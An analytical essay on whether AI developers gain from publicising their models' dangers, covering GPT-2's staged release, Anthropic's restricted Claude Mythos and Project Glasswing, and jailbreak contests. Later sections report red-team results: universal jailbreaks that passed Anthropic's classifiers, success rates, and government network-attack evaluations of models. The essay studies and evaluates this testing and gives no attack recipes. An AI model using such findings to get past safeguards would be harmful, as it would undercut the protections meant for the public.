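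In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) make the same point about larger dangers. They write that announcing that a technology could destroy civilisation "implicitly certifies its immense power". In their view, talk of "rogue" and "autonomous" agents after the Hugging Face incident made OpenAI's failure of corporate security look like an unpredictable quirk of the technology. On this reading, an incident that should have embarrassed OpenAI could have made its agents seem more formidable.

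*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) also provides some experimental evidence, though it is only loosely related to the premise. People who read headlines about AI catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But the headlines were about AI in general, and someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe need not think Claude is better than its rivals at routine work such as bookkeeping.

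Newport's *Dear AI Companies* imagines Ford publishing a slick report which warns that its F-150 pickup trucks might burst into flames, and concludes that Ford can do nothing about this while "less cautious" carmakers exist. Newport finds the idea absurd and accuses AI companies of doing the equivalent, which Newport calls "doom trolling". The analogy casts doubt on the argument that publicised danger sells. Nobody would expect such a report to sell trucks, so it is unclear why a frightening system card would sell a model.

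A model that finds unknown software flaws is dangerous because of the same ability that a bank's security team wants to buy, whereas a truck's tendency to catch fire has nothing to do with how much it can tow. The first premise is plausible when the danger comes from a useful ability, but much weaker when it comes from a defect. A chatbot that a prankster has talked into insulting customers looks unreliable, and so does an agent that deletes a firm's files by mistake. Even a jailbreak that yields instructions for a weapon may show only that the model has memorised a textbook.

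A second objection is that buyers may learn nothing new from the publicised danger. OpenAI could have published Astra's perfect ExploitBench score without rating the model Critical or delaying its release. If the score alone would have impressed security teams, the containment did not cause their interest. To support the premise, a critic would have to show that people who have already seen the scores rate a model more highly when they learn that its developer is restricting it.

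### Who pays for power?

Some audiences clearly value powerful AI. Security teams want a tool that can find flaws before criminals do, and some researchers want to work on the strongest models. Critics mention investors most often. Serazio reasons that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and asks, "What else would all that capital be paying for?"

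One possible reply is that AI developers earn income from ordinary uses of their models. Businesses buy models to write software and answer customers' questions, and a model can do both well without seeming dangerous. An investor who understands this would care about revenue, costs and competitors, and would value a dangerous ability only if the developer could charge for it.

Customers can also pay only for capabilities they can use. A bank outside Astra's first group of testers would have read about a remarkable tool and then bought a weaker version of it. It could try several models on its own tasks before choosing one. The announcement might persuade the bank to run the trial, but the results should then matter more than the publicity.

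Serazio's own research supplies some evidence against the premise, at least for consumers. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The commercials promoted AI for tasks such as organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. If the advertisers had expected danger to sell, they could have used it. This suggests that the companies and their agencies see fear as a poor way to sell AI to households. It doesn't refute Serazio's argument, because commercials are aimed at a different audience from prospectuses and technical reports.

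### Adding up the audiences

The third premise is about a total. For each audience, let *b* be the amount by which the publicity changes the company's value, compared with releasing the same model without it. If there are *n* audiences, the total is

*B* = *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ,

and the premise is true if *B* is greater than zero. The figures that follow are invented and show only how the sum works. Suppose the publicity gains the company 8 units from investors, who now think its model is the most powerful. It loses 5 from business buyers, who worry about reliability, and 1 from consumers. It also adds 1 to expected legal costs. Then *B* = 8 − 5 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the company comes out slightly ahead.

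Small changes can reverse the result. The table changes one figure at a time.

| Situation (all figures invented) | Investors | Business buyers | Consumers | Expected legal and political cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | +8 | −5 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Investors already knew how powerful the model was | +6 | −5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Buyers fear interruptions and accidents more | +8 | −7 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
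| A government might withdraw the model | +8 | −5 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Most business buyers are security firms | +8 | +2 | −1 | −1 | +8 |

In the fourth row, publicity about danger creates a 5% chance that a government will order the company to withdraw a model, which would cost it 40 units. The expected cost is 0.05 × 40, or 2, which turns the small gain into a loss. Any probability above 2.5% would do the same. A rare event can therefore matter more than customers' everyday reactions.

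Anthropic faced this risk in June 2026, when the Trump administration forced it to abruptly cut off access to one of its most advanced models, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reported that the company had brushed off White House concerns that people could get round the guardrails on its Fable 5 model. Anthropic was preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, worth close to a trillion dollars. Semafor noted that an IPO of this kind is hard to manage when a key product "isn't even on the market". Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, stated the problem in the headline: "The government can shut it down".

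The episode is a particular problem for the part of the argument about jailbreaks. Investors may well have learned from the government's alarm that the model was powerful, but they also learned that a weakness in its guardrails could take it off the market.

It also exposes a problem with the sum, which treats each audience's reaction as independent. Investors care about a company largely because of its customers, so they will notice if customers leave. Suppose the investors' score drops by half a unit for every unit the company loses with business buyers. Their 8 falls to 5.5, and the total in the original case becomes 5.5 − 5 − 1 − 1 = −1.5. But if the publicity attracts security firms, investors will see the new contracts and may raise their valuation again.

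The sum also leaves out the effect on recruiting. Semafor reported that most of Anthropic's conflicts with the White House, including its refusal to let the Pentagon use its AI for autonomous weapons, had strengthened its safety-first reputation among the engineers it wants to hire. If that effect were worth 2 units, it would cancel the loss in any of the three middle rows of the table. But the benefit may have come from Anthropic's willingness to defy a powerful customer, and announcing that a model is dangerous might not have the same effect.

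Timing also matters, because a company has more to gain from impressing investors, and more to lose from a ban, just before it sells shares than a year later. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies in September as trying to convince Wall Street that they were sound and growing fast, while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks.

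The third premise is therefore the hardest to defend in general. It may be true of a company that sells mainly to security teams and false of one that sells homework help. Critics who say that fear sells usually point to the ways publicised danger helps a company, while companies that deny it tend to point to the ways it hurts them. Settling the question requires evidence about the size of each effect.

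### Whether warnings distract from present harms

Some critics also argue that talk of future catastrophe helps companies by drawing attention away from the harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, pollution from data centres and the exploitation of workers. A company could benefit from this even if the warnings sold no subscriptions, because it would face less pressure to fix those problems.

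The argument predates the publicity of 2026. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in the reply *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) holds that imagined threats overshadow urgent problems and redirect attention and resources. Luccioni and LaCroix list conflicts they think are overlooked, including strain on electricity grids, water use and the taking of data without permission.

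Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The February 2024 experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

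The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be. If reading about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms, the participants who read about it should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

They mostly did not. In the first experiment, they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. In the third, the difference was 0.12 points and could have been due to chance. Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

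One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. Even if none of the effects existed, three or four of those tests would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so they adjusted their results to allow for this. The drop's adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the threshold. The third and largest experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction, 0.11 points, which was also compatible with chance. The experiments therefore provide some evidence of distraction, but it is weak.

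The experiments have other limits. Participants saw a handful of headlines once, whereas the critics are worried about years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every kind of risk highly, but a minister with one bill to pass or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, accepting that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but saying they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

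Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the critics' argument formally in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, leads companies to frame public debate around future risks, and makes politicians concentrate their bills on future AI. The second premise is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does now. If both premises are true, it follows that talk of existential risk distracts from this harm.

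For each effect they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Their answer on investment is the most relevant to the marketing argument. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they see no evidence that fear caused the growth. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rapid progress then made people worry. This explains the overall trend well, but a frightening announcement could still help one company raise money at a rival's expense.

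They are also sceptical about the executives. Leaders of industries such as tobacco and energy have long dominated policy discussions, usually by playing risks down. On companies' framing of the debate, they point out that Google's chief executive called the Gemini image generator's biased and historically inaccurate pictures "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, which was a response to a present harm.

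Their evidence about politicians comes largely from California, where the governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. California has since passed a law on advanced AI, so the veto is weaker evidence than it was. On the second premise, they argue that attention is not always zero-sum, and that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of existential risk was increasing. But interest in ethics might have grown faster without that talk.

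Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims of distraction are largely unsupported, but they concede that some trade-offs are likely. For example, removing biased material from training data might help with today's harms but do little to prevent extinction. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. His affiliation is a reason to check the paper's arguments carefully, though most of them do not depend on trusting the institute.

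The distraction argument is therefore plausible for particular budgets and bills, but the evidence does not support it as a general claim about the public. A critic could make a better case by showing that a legislature had dropped a measure, such as one on biased hiring software, to work on catastrophic risks.

### Whether warnings bring rules that burden rivals

Other critics suspect that companies warn of danger to get regulated. If the resulting rules are expensive to follow, a large company has an advantage over smaller rivals that may not be able to afford them. Economists call it "regulatory capture" when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests.

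If a licence to develop advanced models cost $10 million a year in tests and legal work, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend a thousandth of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. The large company might then gain more from losing a competitor than it spent on the licence. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that licensing, compliance procedures and thresholds based on computing power could all favour established developers over smaller ones and open-source projects. Luccioni used to work at Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, and so has seen the industry from the side of those the rules might disadvantage.

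The accusation also has supporters in government. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reported that David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. Axios also noted that Sacks and others on the White House's AI policy team came from wealthy technology interests in Silicon Valley.

Luccioni and LaCroix acknowledge that whether rules burden rivals depends on how legislators write them. They mention a 2023 American executive order whose reporting requirements applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a rule burdens the companies that train the largest models and exempts start-ups with small ones, the reverse of what the capture argument predicts. The exemption may not last, because as computing gets cheaper, smaller developers could eventually cross a fixed threshold.

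The capture argument is also in tension with the distraction argument. In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction, executives use talk of existential risk while pushing for self-regulation, and *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* likewise says that the hype reinforces calls for unregulated progress. A company that wants to avoid regulation has little reason to want an expensive licensing system. The arguments are compatible if a company wants strict rules for training models and lax ones for building data centres, or if different companies want different things. But a critic who uses both should say which rules a company wants and which it wants to avoid.

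Swoboda and colleagues object that frightening people is a risky way for a company to win favourable rules, because it can't control what frightened officials do next. Anthropic's experience since then supports this. In June 2026, a week after the government restricted Anthropic's model, Axios (2026) reported an interview in which President Trump said he had regarded the company as a national security threat. Trump also said he did not want to shut it down, and relations seemed to be improving.

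In October, Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement an American company files before selling shares to the public. The company warned investors that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It said it might face investigations, or enforcement that similar rivals would escape. The government could also treat it worse when awarding contracts or deciding on visas for its staff. The existing disputes it listed included a court case over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, and the possible return of export controls.

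The filing needs some care as evidence. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that this filing also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors cannot tell from the list how likely a political backlash is or what it would cost. Anthropic's political trouble also did not come entirely from its safety warnings. Its chief executive had publicly supported Trump's opponent, Kamala Harris, in the 2024 election.

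Still, Anthropic had already incurred several of the costs when it filed. They show that its warnings did not reliably win it favourable treatment, at least from this administration, though the company may still have hoped the warnings would influence regulators. Anthropic also told investors that it expected to keep backing political groups and speaking out on AI policy. That could mean that it believes what it says about the danger, or that it expects a later government to pass rules that burden it less than its rivals.

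## Models announced as too dangerous to release

OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Both companies gave misuse as the reason, and critics accused both of using the warning as advertising. These are cases of visible containment, in which a developer publicly announces restrictions on its own model. They raise four separate questions: whether the model could do what the company said, whether withholding it reduced harm, whether the company benefited, and whether an ordinary release would have brought as much publicity.

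### GPT-2 and its staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text, so it could continue almost any passage a user gave it. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI was releasing a much smaller version and a technical paper, but withholding the full model, the training code and the dataset. The company worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abusive posts.

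OpenAI was fairly open about its doubts. It called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It also reported that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water and produced a reasonable sample only about half the time, even on familiar topics such as Brexit. In a footnote, it disclosed that staff had picked the published samples by hand.

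The coverage was more dramatic than OpenAI's announcement. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to release the model, described a flurry of stories about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release", a phrase OpenAI had not used. The digital rights group EFF objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, discussed accusations that the company wanted hype. OpenAI also had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI researchers had to consider how people might misuse what they released.

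OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, to study each size before releasing the next. The February version had 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model came out in November. Four outside institutions helped to study the risks. In August, OpenAI reported a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had first chosen among the model's attempts, as a propagandist might, so the figure is weak evidence of how credible its unaided writing was. By August, OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large.

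*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Some people there discussed misusing the model, but OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had done it, and those who discussed it seemed to have little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues thought media attention after the announcement had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. If they were right, publicity about the danger had given a few people the idea. Solaiman and colleagues could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who are much harder to observe.

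When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had demonstrated that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda, but their demonstration was not a case of actual misuse.

OpenAI later revised its view of which misuses mattered. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of people who were trying to misuse GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. OpenAI had concentrated on political disinformation, but also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and users who role-played racist fantasies. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), called the fear of releasing GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", though he credited the worry with leading the company to release models gradually and learn from their use.

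### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-wrote the 2019 announcement with six others. The public first learned of Anthropic's own restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, through a data leak that Fortune (2026) reported in March, and Anthropic officially announced it on April 7. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic added that the model had found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

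Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally. Instead it set up Project Glasswing, through which selected organisations could use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Participants who used up their credits would pay $25 for every million tokens the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a model processes.)

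Access changed several times over the following months.

| Date (2026) | Who could use the models | Price per million tokens, read/written |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organisations, for Mythos Preview | $25/$125 after credits |
| June 9 | The public, for Fable 5 with safeguards; vetted partners, for Mythos 5 | $10/$50 for Fable 5 |
| June 12 | Nobody, after a US government order | – |
| July 1 | The public again, for Fable 5; some US organisations, for Mythos 5 | $10/$50 for Fable 5 |
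| October 6 | Security teams could apply for one of three levels of access, including to Mythos 5.1 | – |
| By December | Vetted security and biology researchers, for Mythos 5.2 | $8/$40 |

Fable 5 belonged to the same class of model as Mythos, but it passed requests on some dangerous topics to a weaker model. The June 12 order required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so both models went offline until the government lifted the controls. The current public model, Fable 5.2, and the restricted Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so vetted users get fewer safeguards rather than a more powerful system.

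### The charge of fear-based marketing

Two weeks after the April announcement, Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes him calling the restricted release "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to building a bomb, nearly dropping it on people and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He also suggested some people in the industry use safety as a reason to keep AI in few hands.

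Altman's comparison is unfair in one respect, because Anthropic was initially giving access away, and the $100 million was the value of that free usage. Anthropic also argued that other developers would soon have similar models, in which case the danger would have arrived without it. But Anthropic had built the model and intended to charge for it later. Altman also had his own reasons to make the accusation, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic for customers. According to the security expert Bruce Schneier in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, OpenAI had already responded to Mythos by announcing that it would keep one of its own models from the general public.

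Other critics asked how often Mythos was wrong, since a count of flaws means little without an error rate. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted in April that Anthropic had not yet reported how many findings anyone had validated, and that 99% of the flaws remained unaddressed.

In a May 22 update, Anthropic said Mythos had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were high or critical. More than a third were false alarms or less serious than Mythos had estimated. Anthropic multiplied 6,202 by 0.624 to project nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which assumes that the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones.

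Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers had fixes. Anthropic said this was because maintainers had too many reports to deal with, and that some had asked it to slow down.

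*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger in September. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. The ledger listed 2,736 of the 26,153 findings Anthropic had claimed by then, and only 202 of those were marked as fixed, although the company's dashboard showed 421. Among the flaws whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

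Garrity also doubted Anthropic's latest claim that 91.4% of findings were real, because the ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones. Those 247 are 9% of the whole ledger, which would fit Anthropic's figure, but 55% of the findings that maintainers had fixed or Anthropic had dropped. The true error rate depends largely on the 2,096 reports that were still with maintainers.

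### Whether the capabilities were real

GPT-2 could write fluent text, as OpenAI said, but withholding the largest version made sense only if it was much more dangerous than the smaller ones. Readers in a Cornell study found little difference in credibility. They gave the largest version's text a score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version OpenAI had released in August and 6.07 for the one from May. OpenAI did not have these scores in February, and it later cited the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

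The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos much more thoroughly. It had the model attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. Mythos averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

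The institute cautioned that its network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. It could therefore conclude only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems. In May, a newer version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second attack, which the first version had failed, in three of ten. Shah (2026) reported both results in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

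Most of the disagreement about Mythos is over whether it was much better than its predecessors. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separates finding flaws from turning known flaws into working attacks. To measure the second skill, Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. Mythos's score in April was around seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. Epoch found that the sceptics who had argued the two models were equally good were relying on results from an early version of Mythos or on tests that were too easy to separate the models.

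The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Companies were also spending far more on the search, with help from Anthropic's credits, which may explain some of the rise. Curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, was a better test of what Mythos added because its maintainers had already used several AI tools. Mythos reported five flaws in curl, but only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor.

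Schneier bases his view that Mythos is no better than other models at finding flaws partly on work by the security company Aisle, which he says replicated Anthropic's findings using older, cheaper models. Epoch describes Aisle's claim more narrowly, as a claim that small models could recognise several of the flaws. Recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. Schneier may be right, but neither Aisle's work nor the result from curl settles the matter.

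Anthropic's case is stronger on the ability to turn flaws into attacks, which its researchers say worried them most. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call that ability one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

In July, Anthropic published further evidence in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist forgery even by quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved its key strength. Each bit of strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, reduces the work from about 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. The project took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

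PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. They had every reason to find any mistake in the attack, so their withdrawal is better evidence than any statement by Anthropic. It doesn't confirm the April claims, which were about software flaws, but it makes it harder to argue that Anthropic made up the model's abilities.

Later models bear out Anthropic's April prediction that such abilities would soon spread. On December 1, the AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated network in every completed run. This network was hardened, unlike the one Mythos had beaten in April. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, the network again had no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models extra access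 at the start. Even so, Mythos had led for only a few months.

### Whether withholding them reduced harm

Withholding GPT-2 probably prevented little harm. There seems to have been little risk of harm in the first place, and anyone with enough skill could build a copy, as several groups did. The delay did give researchers time to study how to detect machine-written text. OpenAI's detector eventually identified about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought was too low to rely on the detector alone.

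GPT-2's staged release also influenced other developers. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their own text generator, GROVER, in stages, and Hugging Face withheld some of its models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some experts still recommended staged release four years later, despite the debate over GPT-2. This influence was beneficial if the habit of cautious release is useful for later, more dangerous models, though a sceptic could say that OpenAI had taught the field to be secretive about a harmless one.

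Mythos is harder to judge because Anthropic both withheld the model and helped defenders. It could have given the same credits to the same companies while selling Mythos to everyone, so the restriction itself helped only to the extent that it delayed attackers' access while defenders fixed their software.

Some defenders made good use of the time. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using Opus 4.6. Volunteers who maintain open-source software were much slower, and most of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them were still unfixed in late May. Nobody can count the attacks that an unrestricted Mythos would have made possible. GPT-5.5 went on sale without causing a catastrophe, but Epoch found it much worse than Mythos at developing attacks, so this doesn't show that Mythos would have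 been harmless.

The benefit also depended on later events. On May 22, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent people from misusing a model like Mythos. It released Fable 5 18 days later. It may have finished the necessary work in that time or accepted more risk than its statement implied. Three days after the release, the government's concerns about jailbreaks led to the ban. Anthropic had not convinced the government that its safeguards were sufficient, though the ban doesn't prove that they were inadequate.

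### Whether the companies gained

OpenAI had little to sell in 2019 and did not open its models to outside developers until June 2020, so the fuss over GPT-2 could not have brought it many customers. The fuss could have attracted recruits, and the announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. But researchers OpenAI might have wanted to hire accused it of hype.

Glasswing brought Anthropic a great deal of attention. Schneier called it "very much a PR play" that had worked, with many reporters repeating the company's claims uncritically. But he thought the underlying problem was real and that the world was not ready for it.

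Glasswing also had more direct commercial advantages. It gave some of the world's largest technology companies access to Mythos, which they could learn to depend on before they had to pay. The $100 million in credits presumably cost Anthropic less than that, because it valued them at its own prices. But Anthropic also gave up two months of sales to everybody else. That sacrifice might count as a costly signal, meaning an act too expensive for a company that lacked the quality it was claiming, but only if the lost sales exceeded the value of the publicity. Judging that would require evidence about Anthropic's revenue and valuation.

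Fable 5 came out just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for its share sale. Some critics see the timing as a sign that the whole affair was about the sale. The timing suggests a commercial reason for ending the restriction more strongly than one for imposing it, since investors would presumably prefer a product the company could sell.

### Whether an ordinary release would have brought the same publicity

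GPT-2's writing impressed people independently of the warning. The former intern in KDnuggets, who had struggled to find a single plausible sentence in the output of similar systems they had worked on in 2016, was shocked by GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns. An open release would therefore have attracted attention from specialists. But the essayist in The Gradient found it unsurprising that OpenAI would publish impressive research, and thought its refusal to share the model made this announcement special. When the full model came out in November, the security firm Sophos (2019) still introduced it as the algorithm its creators had first thought too dangerous to release and had now "unleashed". OpenAI would probably not have got this kind of coverage from an ordinary release.

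Mythos was more newsworthy in its own right. It found a flaw that experts had missed for 27 years and an attack on a candidate for a national standard, which would have been news even if the model had been on sale. The leak had also made the model public before Anthropic announced any restriction. Still, the restriction became a large part of the story. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* stressed that one of the three leading AI companies had made a model that it called too dangerous for the public. In June, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) presented the release of Fable 5 as a reversal of that decision, so Anthropic got a second round of publicity from lifting its own restriction.

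Releasing Mythos to everyone in April would also have made news, but perhaps not the news Anthropic wanted. Reporters could have asked why it was selling a tool that found flaws faster than anyone could fix them, and the first serious attack would have made that question much harder to answer. A fairer comparison is with a quiet restriction, in which Anthropic gave Mythos to the same partners and told everyone else it was not yet available. The reason would have been difficult to keep secret with some 50 organisations involved, and silence would have left other software makers less time to prepare. Anthropic therefore had a good public reason to explain the danger, and the explanation was also good advertising.

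## Jailbreak contests and published failures

The public can learn about failures of an AI model's guardrails from contests in which the developer invites people to attack the model, from the developer's own reports, or from outsiders who expose them. Developers have the most control over contests, because they choose the questions, the prizes and what counts as winning. They have some control over their own reports and very little over what outsiders expose. If publicising failures helps companies sell AI, they should gain from all three.

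### Anthropic's public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to jailbreak Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it had fitted with new classifiers that screened questions and answers. Participants had a week to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic was mainly interested in "universal" jailbreaks, single strategies that worked on all eight. Lock makers and cryptographers had run similar contests long before.

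Anthropic's jailbreak contest began without a prize. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It paid the winners $55,000 altogether, including two prizes it had not promised.

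Anthropic had already tested the classifiers in two other ways.

| Test | Attackers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private contest on a prototype, over two months | 183 people, more than 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Automated test of an improved version | 10,000 machine-written prompts | 4.4% succeeded, against 86% without the classifiers |
| Public contest, over one week | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Four passed all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |

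Some of the press coverage was very favourable. MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore* came out while the public contest was still open, so its headline was based on Anthropic's earlier tests. The Decoder was more careful, noting that the classifiers needed more computing power and that Anthropic's researchers did not consider them foolproof. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the private contest had counted only a universal jailbreak as a success. He thought a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps.

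Anthropic benefited from the contest even though it lost. It got about 3,700 hours of attacks for less than $15 an hour, along with data for improving the classifiers, and it ended its report with an invitation to apply for jobs. HackerOne, the security company that helped run the contest, also benefited. Its *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* recommends this kind of testing, which HackerOne supplies, and counts Anthropic among the leaders who "define AI safety best practices".

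### What a contest tells a buyer

A model that survives a jailbreak contest may not be much stronger than one that loses. In the public contest, one participant in 339 found a universal jailbreak. If the prototype in the private contest had been no stronger, and each of the 183 participants had had the same 1-in-339 chance, the probability that all of them would fail is (338/339)¹⁸³, or about 58%. This is only an illustration, because the two contests used different questions and different versions of the classifiers.

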